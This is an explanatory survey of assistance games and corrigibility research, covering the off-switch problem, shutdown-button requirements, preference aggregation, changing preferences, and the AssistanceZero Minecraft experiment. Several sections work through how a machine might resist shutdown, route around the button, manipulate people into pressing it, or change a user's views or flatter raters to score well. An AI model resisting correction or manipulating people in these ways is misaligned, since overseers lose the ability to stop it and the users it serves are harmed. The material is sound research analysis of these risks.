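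Russell argues that even a prior that rules out the truth might do little damage if it includes something close enough. If maximising the nearest available objective gave people 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably still be much better off than without the machine. He is right, but he measures the error by its results, which designers can't see in advance. Suppose a person values a thousand things equally and the machine's objective omits one. The machine may sacrifice the missing thing, which would lose only 0.1% of the total if the person's values simply add up. But if the missing thing is breathable air, the other 999 may be worth nothing without it.

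Alexander concluded that the two sides differ over whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. If it could, Yudkowsky's argument works, and if not, Russell's does.

Ivan Vendrov argues that the objection is about false beliefs rather than deference. Suppose the true objective is among those the machine considers possible, and the machine resists shutdown because it expects to achieve more than people would. If it is right, people are better off when it stays on. If it is wrong, it has false beliefs, which in a capable machine are a problem for almost any approach to alignment. Vendrov doesn't take this as proof that Russell's approach will work, because training may favour machines that act effectively over machines that accurately judge their own uncertainty.

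The alignment researcher Paul Christiano answered that uncertainty about human objectives doesn't provide a way to learn them correctly, even in the limit of unlimited data. Many researchers wanted machines to accept correction so that nobody would have to solve that problem first. Christiano considers fully updated deference a good argument that uncertainty can't remove the need to solve it. From a conversation with Russell, Christiano understood him to accept that the problem may be hard in the limit, but to hope that cognitive science can keep up with AI and always provide a good enough prior.

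Vendrov's and Christiano's arguments are compatible. Fully updated deference adds no new way for a machine to be wrong about people, as Vendrov says, but people want an off switch in case a machine is wrong in ways they didn't foresee. Russell's machine lets people switch it off in many such cases, but not when the mistake is in the assumptions it uses to interpret their attempt to do so.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, David Thorstad argues that an emphatic request to shut down is credible evidence that continuing could be catastrophic, so a machine would have to be badly confused about human preferences, or nearly indifferent to them, to ignore it. Thorstad gives the example of a pet dog that doesn't always obey but isn't going to eat anyone. This makes resistance in a catastrophe less likely than the bare argument suggests, at least if the machine considers catastrophe possible.

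### What a shutdown button has to do

Soares and colleagues turned the demand for a reliable switch into five requirements. A machine with a shutdown button should:

1. shut down when someone presses the button;
2. have no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing it;
3. have no incentive to press it or get someone else to press it;
4. build other machines, or modify itself, only in ways that preserve obedience to shutdown commands;
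5. otherwise pursue its normal objective.

The second and third requirements are in tension. Suppose a machine expects a utility of 10 from continuing to operate. If its designers assign a utility of 5 to shutting down, it has reason to stop people from pressing the shutdown button. If they assign 20, it has reason to get someone to press the button, perhaps by behaving dangerously.

The obvious solution is to make the two equal and keep them equal as circumstances change. In this method, called utility indifference, the machine receives an adjustment when someone presses the button:

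adjustment = expected value if nobody presses the button − expected value of shutting down

The machine then won't give up anything to change the chance that someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues found that it also won't give up anything to keep the button working. If it writes software for heavy machinery on a building site, it won't accept even a slight delay to make the machinery stop on command, because the adjustment compensates it for any harm the machinery causes by failing to stop during a shutdown.

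Indifference also gives the machine an odd incentive to have the button pressed after bad news. Suppose the machine gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so the toss is worth 5. It could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then go unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected value without a press would be 10. The adjustment gives the machine the same value after a press, so building the arm raises the value of the toss from 5 to 10, and the machine builds it.

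### A sign error in the reward function

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) tested whether assistants that learn people's preferences meet these requirements. The assistant chooses between a bold action and a cautious one. The reward parameter, θ, is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The cautious action is always worth 1. The bold action is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1.

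There is a 10% chance that the programmers made a sign error and wrote 2 + 52θ. A faulty assistant values the bold action at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes the bold action whatever it learns about θ. The human loses 50 in the 5% of games where the assistant is faulty and θ is 1, which lowers her average payoff by 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. The other 95% of games can add at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so her expected payoff is negative whatever orders she gives.

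Carey then let the human give a shutdown instruction after the assistant has chosen the bold action but before it does any damage. Shutting down is worth 0 to the human. The faulty assistant ignores the instruction because it expects at least 2 from continuing. The instruction may lead the assistant to infer correctly that θ is 1, but its faulty formula then gives continuing an expected value of 54.

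If the programmers hard-code the assistant to obey the instruction, she can order the cautious action and shut the assistant down if it does anything else. She then gets 1 in 90% of games and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.9. But this fails if the assistant can reach the same result by a route that avoids the button. Carey tried several repairs:

| Shutdown arrangement | What the faulty assistant does | Expected result for the human | Requirement it violates |
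|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant decides whether to obey | Ignores the instruction | Negative | Shut down on command |
| Obedience hard-coded, button avoidable | Goes round the button | Negative | Don't prevent shutdown |
| Large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as a sound assistant also does | 0 | Don't seek shutdown |
| Indifference, detour slightly costly | Takes the normal route and shuts down | 0.9 possible | None in this game |
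| Indifference, detour slightly profitable | Goes round the button | Negative | Don't prevent shutdown |

The assistant might benefit from going around the button if, for instance, it could use the button's parts for something else. Carey points out that going around the button is also like building a successor without a button, which violates the fourth requirement.

These examples are consistent with the off-switch theorem, which assumes that the assistant has the right probabilities for the value of its action. Carey objects that a shutdown button is supposed to work when something else has failed, so it shouldn't depend on an error-free prior and reward function. The sign error's loss of 50 is convenient for the arithmetic, and the 10% error rate is invented. But Carey notes that a faulty prior or discount rate could cause the same problem.

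### What an assistant gains by disobeying

An assistant that always obeyed would avoid most of these failures, but it would also repeat every mistake its owner makes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, analyzes this tradeoff. In its model, a person orders an action in each round, and the robot decides whether to carry it out or do what it thinks she would prefer.

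The earlier guest, with a β of 1, values tea 1 unit more than coffee but orders coffee 27% of the time. Once a robot has learned her preference, it can serve tea every time, which gains an average of 0.27 units per drink over obeying her but means disobeying 27% of her orders. Milli and colleagues call this gain the autonomy advantage. They proved that the advantage is never negative for a robot that has the right model and maximises expected reward, and that such a robot should sometimes disobey unless the person is perfectly rational. The more mistakes a person makes, the larger the eventual advantage, though the robot also takes longer to learn what the person wants.

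The advantage can turn into a loss if the model lacks something the person cares about. Suppose that on one day in five the guest has to work late, and coffee is then worth 3 more to her than tea. She orders coffee on 95% of those days. A robot that can't represent working late sees her order tea about 59% of the time overall and concludes that she slightly prefers it. If it always serves tea, it gains 0.27 on ordinary days but loses about 2.86 on late ones:

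0.8 × 0.27 − 0.2 × 2.86 = −0.36 per drink

She would be better off with a robot that just did as she asked. Milli and colleagues found the same in simulations with ten possible actions and ten features, which are properties of an action that affect its value. Robots whose models left out some of these features obeyed too little and could do worse than blindly obedient ones. Robots whose models added irrelevant properties obeyed more than they needed to but still gained from their autonomy. Designers should therefore prefer a model with too many properties to one with too few.

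They also proposed a way for a robot to detect that its model of a person's preferences lacks a feature. Suppose the model assumes that a drink's value depends only on sweetness, and the robot can serve drinks with a sweetness of 1, 2 or 3. Someone who likes sweetness should order the 3, and someone who dislikes it should order the 1. A person who orders the 2 has therefore either made a mistake or cares about something else, and the second explanation becomes likelier if she keeps ordering it.

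The test uses a robot that picks the reward function under which the human's orders are most probable, instead of averaging over all of them. After a single order, this robot obeys whenever some reward function in its model would make that order the best choice. During a trial period, it obeys every order and checks whether it would have carried out each one if it had seen no others. If it often would not have, it concludes that its model is inadequate and keeps obeying. With a trial of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing from the model, and just as well when none were.

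Its choices also don't depend on β, how rational it assumes she is. A wrong β makes it overestimate or underestimate all her preferences by the same factor, which doesn't change their ranking. If a robot starts from a prior, a wrong β can change its choices, because β determines how much weight her orders have against the prior.

Carey showed that the test can miss errors in how the robot classifies actions. Suppose the robot treats a good action and a bad one as the same, and always performs the bad one. During the trial the person keeps ordering the good one. The robot predicts her orders perfectly and passes its own test. It then performs the bad action in every round, so if the good action was shutting down, it never shuts down after the trial.

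### More than one decision

A correct model of the human doesn't guarantee deference if the assistant has future decisions to make. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave extended the off-switch game to many rounds. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the assistant has two possible actions. It proposes the first, and Alice tells it to switch off. In a single-round game, it would obey. But the second action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 per round. If the assistant stays on, does nothing for the rest of the first round, and then proposes the second action, it can expect 0.5 × 10 × 99 = 495 from the remaining rounds, so it ignores her instruction.

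The repair is to let Alice say "wait" as well as "switch off". If she wants the assistant to try something else, she can tell it to wait, so telling it to switch off means that nothing else it could propose is worth having. This works only if she knows the value of all its other options.

Freedman and Gleave expect people to make more mistakes when they have to judge long plans, which gives the assistant more reason to overrule them. The assistant could ask about one small step at a time, but then a household robot would need permission to pick up a mug, rinse a plate and touch a cushion. A commenter objected that small steps aren't always easier to judge. A person who approves each bit a machine sends over the internet can't tell what the whole message will do.

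Some of these failures are mild. The assistant in the 100-round game disobeys by pausing to ask about something else, but it doesn't carry out the plan Alice rejected. Freedman and Gleave suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree and studying which near misses are safe. That approach is reasonable for an assistant with a sound model. Gleave acknowledges that the problem is more serious when the model is faulty and learning has ended. An assistant convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream may attribute a request for chocolate to a bias against admitting such a plain taste.

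### Corrigibility without uncertainty

Carey suggests a small shutdown module that programmers can check line by line. It would watch for shutdown commands and override everything else. The rest of the system should have no incentive to remove or ignore the module and a slight incentive to keep it, even if the prior or the reward function is wrong. Carey thinks such a system is feasible within the assistance game but doesn't build one. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) designed a safety layer that could be added to any utility-maximising machine, however advanced. The layer counteracts the machine's incentive to resist changes to its goals, and the machine acquires an incentive to protect the important parts of the layer. Holtman's proof covers a large class of "non-hostile universes", which excludes those with attackers powerful enough to break the layer.

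Other proposals change the machine's goal. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) suggests giving it the goal of being shut down, so that a machine that escaped human control would switch itself off. The proposal deliberately drops the requirement that a machine shouldn't seek shutdown. Soares and colleagues had warned that a machine with this goal might manipulate or threaten people into pressing the shutdown button. Max Harms, in an interview with Wilbin, proposes training a machine to have corrigibility as its only goal, since any other goal, such as curing cancer, would give it a reason to resist correction. People would then have to direct the machine to do anything useful.

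A different approach, based on Thornley's work, trains machines to have no preference between histories of different lengths. They still try to do well within whatever time they have, but not to get more of it. In a version Thorstad examines, a machine collects coins on a grid and can lengthen the game by pressing a button. The training rewards it for making each length equally likely. Suppose the short game offers 1 coin and the long one 100. An ordinary machine chooses the long game and gets 100, while the neutral machine chooses each half the time and averages 50.5. The researchers' measure of usefulness gives both machines a perfect score, because it compares each result with the best possible for a game of that length. Thorstad objects that there are often good reasons to prefer a longer game, and that the loss from being neutral has no upper limit.

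Shutdown can also have strict priority over everything else, as *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* recommends. Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* develops this idea in most detail. The assistant has five separate utilities, in descending order of weight:

| Utility | What it rewards |
|---|---|
| Deference | Waiting for approval before acting |
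| Switch access | Keeping the off switch working |
| Truthfulness | Making only true statements |
| Caution | Avoiding irreversible effects |
| Task | Doing the job |

The weights are far enough apart that doing well on the task can't make up for failing to defer. Suppose the task utility ranges from −10 to 10 with a weight of 1, and the weights for caution, truthfulness and deference are 21, 22 and 43. Waiting scores +1 for deference and acting without approval scores −1, a weighted difference of 2 × 43 = 86. Acting could gain at most 21 from caution, 44 from truthfulness and 20 from the task, a total of 85. The assistant therefore waits, no matter how sure it is of its plan or how often the human makes mistakes.

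This avoids the problem of fully updated deference, because learning more about the human's preferences never changes the first utility. It also means the assistant asks before picking up the mug, and a self-driving car would wait for the toddler's approval. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent. For example, an assistant that always waits for approval from someone who approves bad plans is corrigible but harmful. The proof that the design benefits people assumes that they switch the assistant off whenever they should expect its plan to be worse than doing nothing.

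The five utilities must also be right. Nayebi proves that small errors in learning them cause only a small probability of failure, but a sign error like Carey's in the deference utility would be very large. Even so, it is much easier to check whether an assistant waited for approval than whether it has understood what someone wants from life.

The guarantee for longer tasks covers only assistants that heavily discount future rewards. One of its conditions requires a safety margin to exceed 2 × (sum of the weights) × γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and the task's weight is multiplied by the task's largest possible value. The margin is smaller than the weight on caution, which is the second-lowest weight, so the sum is more than four times caution's weight. The condition can therefore hold only if γ/(1 − γ) is below 1/8, which means γ is below 1/9. Raising all the weights doesn't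 help, because both sides grow together. An assistant covered by the theorem must value a reward one step away at less than a ninth of the same reward now, so it could hardly plan a task with many steps.

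## Conflicting, changing and incomplete preferences

The assistants described so far each serve one person with one reward parameter, θ. But "our objectives" belong to many people, who disagree, change their minds and sometimes have no settled preference between two options. Better inference can't remove these difficulties. For example, an assistant could know exactly what everyone wants today and still not know whose wishes to follow.

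### Adding up people's utilities

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about acting on behalf of a group. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* explains, AI researchers use it to argue that a machine should add up people's preferences. It has four premises:

1. Each person's preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, so a utility function can represent them.
2. The machine's preferences meet the same conditions.
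3. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the machine.
4. Everyone agrees on the probabilities.

It follows that the machine must maximise a weighted sum:

machine's utility = w₁ × utility of person 1 + w₂ × utility of person 2 + …

The weights stay the same whatever the options are.

Once gambles are allowed, the premises are demanding enough to force a machine to add utilities, though they look mild. Suppose a machine can give a concert ticket to Anna or Ben, worth 1 to whoever gets it, or give each of them a book worth 0.4. To protect the worse-off person, the machine scores each outcome by the lower of the two utilities. The ticket scores 0 whoever gets it, because the other person gets nothing. Tossing a coin for it therefore also scores 0, and the machine hands out the books. But Anna and Ben both prefer the coin toss, because it is worth 0.5 to each of them, so the machine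 violates the third premise.

The machine could instead work out each person's expected utility and rank the options by the lower of the two. It would then prefer the coin toss to giving the ticket to either Anna or Ben, while being indifferent between those two options. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions forbid this ranking, because under them a gamble can't be better than both of its possible results. Many people would call the ranking fair. Anyone who does should reject the second premise, and then the theorem no longer applies.

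The fourth premise is also doubtful. If Anna is 90% sure of rain tomorrow and Ben is 90% sure of sunshine, both would happily bet the ticket on the weather, since each expects a value of 0.9 from the bet. A machine that weights them equally assigns the bet a total value of 1, because exactly one of them will win. It would therefore give them books worth 0.6 each, a total of 1.2, although both would rather bet.

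The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because someone who had an equal chance of being any member of the group would want the highest average utility. In *Human Compatible*, Russell draws on Harsanyi and takes a broadly utilitarian position, in which the machine counts everyone's preferences. A machine loyal only to its owner would harm other people whenever that helped the owner. But a machine that weighted everyone equally might leave its owner's dinner uncooked to help people in greater need, and few customers would buy it.

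### Malice and envy

Harsanyi's sum counts everything people prefer, even a wish that somebody else should suffer. Harsanyi wanted to leave such preferences out, arguing that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt another. Russell's proposal to "zero out" sadism and envy follows this view.

Envy can look just like malice. Suppose A is Alice's welfare, B is Bob's, and Alice minds half of any amount by which he is better off:

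Alice's utility = A − 0.5 × (B − A) = 1.5A − 0.5B

Bob's welfare now counts against hers, as it would if she simply wished him ill. She would give up 1 unit of her own welfare to reduce his by more than 3 units.

Suppose a machine can raise Bob's welfare by 4 without taking anything from anyone, but three neighbours envy him as Alice does. Helping Bob would lower each neighbour's utility by 2, so the total would change by 4 − 6 = −2 and the machine does nothing. If it ignores envy, the total rises by 4 and it helps Bob. Ignoring envy seems right here, but a rule that ignored all preferences about relative position would also ignore a runner's wish to win a race. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists relative preferences, along with the preferences of evil people, among the problems still to be solved.

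Ignoring malice can also violate Harsanyi's third premise. Suppose Alice and Bob dislike each other so much that each counts the other's gain as a loss twice as large. Both would object if each received a gift worth 1, since each would end up at 1 − 2 = −1. A machine that ignored their malice would give them the gifts anyway.

One could reply that the theorem should apply only to preferences about one's own welfare, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* agrees that it suits these best. The machine would then have to separate them from a person's other preferences. That is difficult when the person is a parent, whose concern for a child's happiness is part of what the parent wants from life.

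### Comparing strengths of preference

Even if everyone is kind, adding utilities requires a common scale. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, give a set of utilities for two people in which the best compromise is nobody's favourite. Suppose the utilities are for a holiday that Anna and Ben will take together:

| | Beach | City | Mountains |
|---|---|---|---|
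| Anna | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Total with Anna's numbers tripled | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

The city wins on the original numbers, but the beach wins if Anna's are tripled. Tripling them doesn't change her choices. On either scale, for example, she is indifferent between the city and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of the beach and a one-third chance of the mountains. The assistant therefore can't tell from her behaviour which scale is correct, no matter how much of it the assistant sees.

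The assistant needs a further assumption. In an earlier paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) assume that each person's utilities add up to 1, as they do in the table. Another convention gives everyone's best option 1 and worst option 0. The two conventions can favor different options. Suppose one person's utilities for the beach, the city and a third option are 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and the other's are 0, 0.5 and 0.5. The beach has the highest total under the first convention, with 0.8 to the city's 0.7, but the city wins under the second by 1.25 to 1.

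Both conventions can also miss how much each person has at stake. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives the example of one person who finds a mask inconvenient and another who may become severely ill if the first doesn't wear one. With only two options, either convention can score each person's preferred option at 1 and the other at 0, which makes the decision a tie. Nearly everyone would say that the illness matters more, which is reasonable, but utility theory doesn't supply that moral judgement.

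### When exaggeration pays

People may not reveal their preferences honestly if an assistant will combine them with other people's. In a multi-principal assistance game, one assistant serves several humans and tries to maximise the total of their rewards, while each human tries to maximise her own. Each human may therefore gain by misleading the assistant, unlike the human in an ordinary assistance game.

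Suppose the assistant asks Anna and Ben for their holiday utilities and requires each set to add up to 1. If both are honest, they go to the city and get 0.4 each. If Anna claims to value only the beach, the totals become 1 for the beach, 0.4 for the city and 0.6 for the mountains. She gets the beach, worth 0.6 to her, and Ben gets nothing. Ben's best response is to claim to value only the mountains. The assistant then has to toss a coin between beach and mountains, and each can expect only 0.3. Both would have done better if both had been honest, but neither gains by being honest while the other lies.

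The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that a rule for group decisions can prevent people from ever gaining by acting strategically only if it lets one person decide, limits the result to two options, or chooses at random between rules of those kinds.

The same problem affects assistants that learn by watching people. Some programs match the average of the demonstrations they see. If Ben wants 2 hours of heating a day and Anna wants 6, honest demonstrations lead such a program to provide 4. Anna can get 6 by demonstrating 10 while Ben still demonstrates 2. Fickinger and colleagues devised a fast algorithm that finds the most effective misleading demonstration in more complicated cases, so people can't rely on manipulation being too hard to calculate.

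They propose learning from actions that matter to the person performing them. Suppose a robot cook will make one dish for three flatmates, choosing the dish with the most votes and breaking ties at random. Anna values curry at 0.6, pasta at 0.4 and stew at 0, and the others have voted for pasta and stew. If she votes for curry, the result is a three-way tie, worth about 0.33 to her. If she votes for pasta, she gets pasta, worth 0.4. So if voting only means ticking a box, she should vote for pasta. But if each person votes by choosing her own dinner tonight, and tonight's dinner matters as much as the shared one, choosing curry is worth 0.6 + 0.33 = 0.93 to Anna and choosing pasta only 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8.

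Fickinger and colleagues call such arrangements collegial. They calculated that, with three voters and three options, making the vote matter as much as the result reduces the share of possible preferences open to manipulation from a third to a ninth. Honesty is always best if people care enough about their own actions compared with what the assistant does later. They suggest that Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that pranksters trained to make racist remarks within a day of its release in 2016, would have been safe if it had learned from people's work accounts.

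This remedy works well for small decisions but less well as the assistant's later actions become more important. Caring about one evening's dinner is unlikely to keep people honest if the assistant will use their choices to plan a city. Honest choices may also reveal too little. If Anna and Ben each book a holiday alone, she goes to the beach and he goes to the mountains, and the assistant never learns that both quite like city holidays.

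To learn more, Fickinger and colleagues designed an assistant that carries out each person's choice only the first time she makes it, so she works her way down her list. The best possible total divided by this assistant's total grows no faster than about √(M log M), where M is the number of options. Ignoring constants, that bound is about 21 for 100 options, so the assistant's total could still be far from the best.

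### Choosing a voting rule

No rule for combining people's preferences is perfect, so designers have to decide which faults to accept. In *Social Choice for AI Alignment* (2024), Vincent Conitzer, Russell and colleagues argue that designers should use social choice theory, which studies how groups can make decisions. Developers who train a model on human feedback must decide whose feedback to collect, what form it should take and how to combine it when people disagree. Social choice theorists have long studied which desirable properties a voting rule can have at the same time.

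Developers already use voting rules, perhaps without realising it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* reports a finding that RLHF with many raters is equivalent to the Borda count, in which options earn points for their position in each voter's ranking. Suppose three raters rank three answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, with 2 points for first place and 1 for second. B wins with 7 points, A gets 6 and C gets 2, although three of the five raters prefer A to B. Without C, A would have won. A developer might accept this result because B is nobody's last choice, but should know that the method produces it.

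Even a sound voting rule can be applied to answers to the wrong question. Suppose a company asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can reproduce copyrighted stories, and most say yes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that this survey measures users' enjoyment but ignores the authors' claims, and suggests that copyright holders might have a veto. Social choice theory can describe the effects of a veto, but somebody still has to decide who deserves one.

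### Which self should the assistant serve?

A person's preferences can conflict over time. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order a burger. Refusing would follow her earlier instruction, but she is an adult choosing what to eat.

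Russell raises the same problem by asking whether a machine should help a person as she is in 2022, as she will be in 2035, or as some average of the two. Freezing people's preferences isn't a good answer, because babies have to acquire most of theirs. Russell suggests that babies do this partly by adopting preferences that explain the behaviour of people around them, much as in inverse reinforcement learning.

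Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, extended the Markov decision process to study the danger that an assistant will make people easier to satisfy. At each step, the assistant's action can change both the state of the world and the person's θ. Each possible θ assigns a score to any action, even one taken when the person had a different θ. This matters because people have opinions about how others should treat them after their preferences change.

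In their main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him with his ordinary views or restores them. The rewards per step are:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with ordinary views | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts with ordinary views and the assistant scores each action by the views he holds at the time. Over ten steps, doing nothing is worth a total of 100. Showing him conspiracy theories loses 100 on the first step but gains 100 on each of the next nine, for a total of 800. Changing his views scores higher than doing nothing if there are at least three steps. Carroll and colleagues proved more generally that an assistant that plans far enough ahead will make a permanent change to a person if the changed person would give higher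 average rewards than the assistant could ever get from the original one.

The assistant in this example knows both reward functions exactly, so Russell's usual remedy of staying uncertain and learning more doesn't help. Making Bob's views part of the state and using a single reward function doesn't help either, because a designer would still have to choose which of his views to use when scoring each action.

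### Eight ways to score a changing person

Carroll and colleagues compared eight criteria, using Bob and several other examples. One example, which they adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man who longs to be a poet but would hate being one. Another is clickbait, which gets a click now but makes the user trust later recommendations less.

| What the assistant maximises | What it does with ordinary Bob | Main weakness |
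|---|---|---|
| Reward by his views at each moment | Converts him | Rewards changing people to suit the assistant |
| Reward by his final views | Converts him, even with only one step | Ignores any objection he had beforehand |
| Reward by his initial views | Leaves him alone | Would keep a conspiracy theorist as he is, and would push the poet into misery |
| Reward by the views he would have had without the assistant | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping people's views improve, and still pushes the poet |
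| Reward at each moment, without altering how his views would have developed | Leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |
| Reward from the next step only | Leaves him alone | Chooses clickbait and can't plan |
| Reward by one set of views that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Requires the designer to choose, and may still change the person |
| Only what every possible version of him prefers to inaction | Leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |

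The first two criteria resemble common practice. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time count each click when it happens, as the first criterion does. RLHF resembles the second because raters judge an answer after reading it, so a model can score well by flattering them or hiding information from them.

Changing how far ahead the assistant plans helps with some examples and makes others worse. If it plans over only two steps, it has no reason to convert Bob, because the initial loss cancels the later gain. But it has the most reason to use clickbait when it looks only one step ahead. YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid clickbait.

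The last criterion is the safest, since no version of Bob can say that the assistant made things worse than doing nothing would have. But ordinary Bob objects to any conversion and the conspiracy theorist objects to anything that leaves him unconverted, so the assistant does nothing. The criterion would be no more useful to Diana. When she is lying tired on the sofa, scrolling through her phone, she doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she is active, she is glad of the nudge and wants more.

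Carroll and colleagues gave Diana's two states the same rewards as Bob's. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but not want the assistant to convert Bob. A formula that uses only the rewards must treat the two cases alike, so the designer needs another way to decide which influences are legitimate. This is strong evidence against a universal criterion, though designers could still choose a different criterion for each product. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, since teachers, therapists and friends often influence people in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count.

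### Is there a utility function to find?

Someone may also lack a settled preference at a single moment. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives the example of choosing between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A person might think hard about this choice and find neither option better.

Someone who can't choose between staying and moving may not see the two options as equally good. If both had a utility of 50 for her, an extra month's pay for moving would raise its utility to, say, 51, and she would choose to move. If she still can't choose, no pair of numbers fits her preferences. Philosophers call values incommensurable when they can't be weighed on a common scale. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites experiments in which people's preferences had such gaps, and concludes that a utility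 function is at best an approximation.

An assistant can allow for a person's biases and mistakes if there is a right answer for her to be mistaken about, but there may not be one. Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that assistance games can express uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether she has one. Spizzirri relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If Berlin is right, the weights an assistant is trying to learn for these values don't exist.

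The difference affects what the assistant does. Suppose it assigns a 51% chance to staying being worth 10 to the woman and moving 0, and a 49% chance to the reverse. On average, staying is worth 5.1 and moving 4.9, so it favours staying. It expects a correct answer from her to add another 4.9, so it asks. When she says she can't choose, an assistant that assumes noisy rationality treats this as evidence that the options are nearly equal. It may then recommend moving because of the extra month's pay, even though she has already said that the pay doesn't settle the choice.

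The obvious repair is to let the assistant leave some options unranked against each other. It could score freedom and security separately and call one option better only if it scores at least as high on both and higher on one. If staying scores 9 for freedom and 2 for security, one foreign country scores 3 and 8, and another scores 2 and 7, the assistant can advise against the last country and leave the woman to choose between the other two options.

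Economists have traditionally objected that other people could exploit someone with gaps in her preferences. She might swap an offer to move with the bonus for the chance to stay, then swap that for an offer to move without the bonus, and so lose a month's pay for nothing. But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* notes that she can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. Gaps in her preferences therefore needn't make her irrational.

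Spizzirri objects that an incomplete ranking only postpones the problem, because the assistant must eventually act. It can use hidden weights, pick arbitrarily, or ask the person every time, and Spizzirri considers asking every time unworkable at scale. The objection is convincing for a system that moderates millions of posts and has to weigh free expression against safety in each one, but much less so for a personal assistant, which can order groceries unaided and leave a decision about emigrating to the person.

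A defender of utility functions could also appeal to preferences about one's own preferences. The woman may not know how to weigh freedom against security, but she may want to decide as her parents did, or to give most weight to her children's future. Spizzirri replies that these higher-order preferences can conflict too, and so can any preferences about how to resolve that conflict. Appealing to them is therefore not a general method for resolving conflicts, but it can still work for a person whose higher-order preferences agree. It might settle how to treat Alice's request for a burger, for instance, if she still endorses her old instruction when she asks. If she has also changed her mind about the instruction, it doesn't help.

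The best defence of utility functions is that they are useful approximations. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* accepts this for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade quality against price or time against comfort. The hotel bookings in the off-switch game are such tasks. But a proof that assumes a utility function establishes nothing about decisions where the approximation fails, and an assistant built on that assumption has no way to recognise such decisions.

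*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that machines should follow standards suited to their role instead of aiming to satisfy preferences. The people affected by an assistant would agree on what a good assistant does. The assistant would help someone make a hard choice without pretending to know the answer, let her values develop without manipulating them, and refuse to harm others. This handles Diana and the emigrant better than a single utility function does, but people would still have to agree on the standards, and they may disagree about those as much as about other things. The assistant also wouldn't assume it knew anyone's preferences for certain, so the proposal would keep Russell's second principle while giving up the first.

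## Assistance games in practice

Most of the assistance games described so far have only a few possible goals, such as a sandwich or soup. A person who wants help with a real task could have any of an enormous number of goals in mind. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), including Russell, trained an assistant for a building game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. By their count, earlier studies had used fewer than 20.

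### Helping to build an unseen house

The game takes place in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with cubic blocks. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, and each cell holds one of ten materials, including air. The human sees a transparent blueprint of the house she wants, while the assistant sees only the blocks and what she does. Either player can move, place a block, break one or wait. Each has more than 20,000 actions, though most are impossible at any given moment. The houses came from an earlier project in which people built whatever they liked, and the researchers set some aside for testing.

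The reward parameter θ is the finished house. Placing or breaking a block earns both players 1 if it brings the structure a step closer to the blueprint and −1 if it takes it a step further from it. If a block has probability p of being right, the expected immediate reward for placing it is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is positive only when p is above one half. For some jobs, the assistant can be more than 50% sure of a block while knowing little about θ. Once the human has outlined a foundation, the assistant can dig out the middle, but it needs to know much more about the house before it can add decorations.

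Laidlaw and colleagues first fixed a simulated human player, which turns the game into a POMDP for the assistant alone. They trained the assistant with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and it learned to do almost nothing. An untrained assistant that picks one of the nine solid materials at random is right at most one time in nine, so each block it places loses at least 0.78 reward on average, while waiting loses nothing. PPO could not easily detect the benefits of better guesses, because the shared reward also depends on the human's actions and even a sensible guess is sometimes wrong.

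PPO did slightly better when the researchers rewarded the assistant only for its own actions and added a training signal for correct blocks. They warn that this change could be dangerous, because an assistant that earns nothing from the human's work has a reason to stop her from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

### Predicting the goal, then planning

The researchers' algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates inferring what the human wants from choosing how to act. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero must be given the rules for winning and the result of each move. An assistant has neither, because the reward depends on θ and the next state depends partly on the human.

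The network therefore makes two extra predictions from the history of play: the probability of each material in every cell of the finished house, and the human's next action. Like AlphaZero's network, it also suggests promising actions and estimates the total reward still to come. Before each move, the program repeats the following steps many times:

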